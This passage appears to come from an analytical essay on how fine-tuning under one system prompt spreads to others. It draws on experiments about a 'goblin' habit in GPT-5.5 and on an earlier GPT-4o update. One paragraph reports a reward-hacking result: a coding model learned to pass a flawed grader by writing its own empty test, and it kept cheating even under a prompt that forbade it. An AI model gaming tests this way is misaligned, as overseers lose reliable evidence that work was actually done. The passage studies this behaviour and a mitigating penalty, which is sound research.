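In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a controlled version of the goblin case. They fine-tuned small open models on ordinary user requests paired with answers that mentioned goblins. They used the same examples for every model but varied the system prompt. One system prompt used the opening sentence of the real Nerdy prompt.

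After training with that sentence, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than with other prompts, so the habit was largely limited to that prompt. The habit spread much more after training with "You are a helpful assistant": Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses with that prompt and 39.4% with others. The team suggests that a model has a default character that influences it under every prompt, and that the effects of training spread further when the training prompt evokes a similar character.

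Earlier training also made a difference. In one experiment, the first stage taught the goblin habit with no added system prompt, and the second taught it with a specific one. The table gives the share of responses that mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of the second prompt:

| Training | With the second-stage prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
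| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second stage barely affected responses under other prompts on its own, but after the first stage it raised mentions in those responses from 46.4% to 68.0%. If reused examples had already made goblins part of GPT-5.5's general style, further training on the Nerdy personality could likewise have made them more common under other prompts.

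The 0.4% rate is consistent with OpenAI's finding of nearly equal relative growth. If a model originally mentioned goblins in one response in 10,000, a rise to 0.4% would be a 40-fold increase. OpenAI published relative changes without the underlying rates, so the two results can't be compared directly.

These goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on coding problems, always with a prompt describing an expert programmer. A flaw in the grader let the model pass by writing its own empty test. The model never did this before training, but afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of responses with the training prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. A reward applied under one prompt can therefore change behaviour under others, even when no data is reused.

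### Comparing the two cases

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI changed the balance among reward signals for the model's general behaviour. In the goblin case, it applied a reward under one prompt, and the effect appeared under others. Both changes happened between model versions. OpenAI does not describe changing reward weights during a training run, so neither case is evidence about schedules or adaptive weights.

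The difference affects which remedies could work. Zhao, Wu and colleagues add a penalty when the model's responses without a system prompt drift from those of the original model. When Qwen3-4B was trained with the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. In the coding experiment, it reduced cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The penalty doesn't require a detector for goblins or cheating, so it could limit a trait that nobody has noticed. It would have been less suitable for the GPT-4o update, which was meant to change the model's default behaviour.

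Neither account gives the reward weights or the absolute rate of the trait before and after the change. For GPT-4o, the memory changes, the fresher data and the choice of a version that users returned to more often may have contributed. Retraining once with the ratings reward alone and once with everything except that reward would show how much the reward mattered and whether the combination was necessary.

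Four training runs, with and without the Nerdy reward on filtered and unfiltered examples, could separate the effect of transfer between prompts from that of reused data on the goblin habit. If goblins spread to other prompts when the reward was present and the examples were filtered, direct transfer would be enough to explain the habit. If they appeared only with unfiltered examples, the reused data would be necessary. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data as part of the same response, so a later model without the habit would not show which measure had worked.
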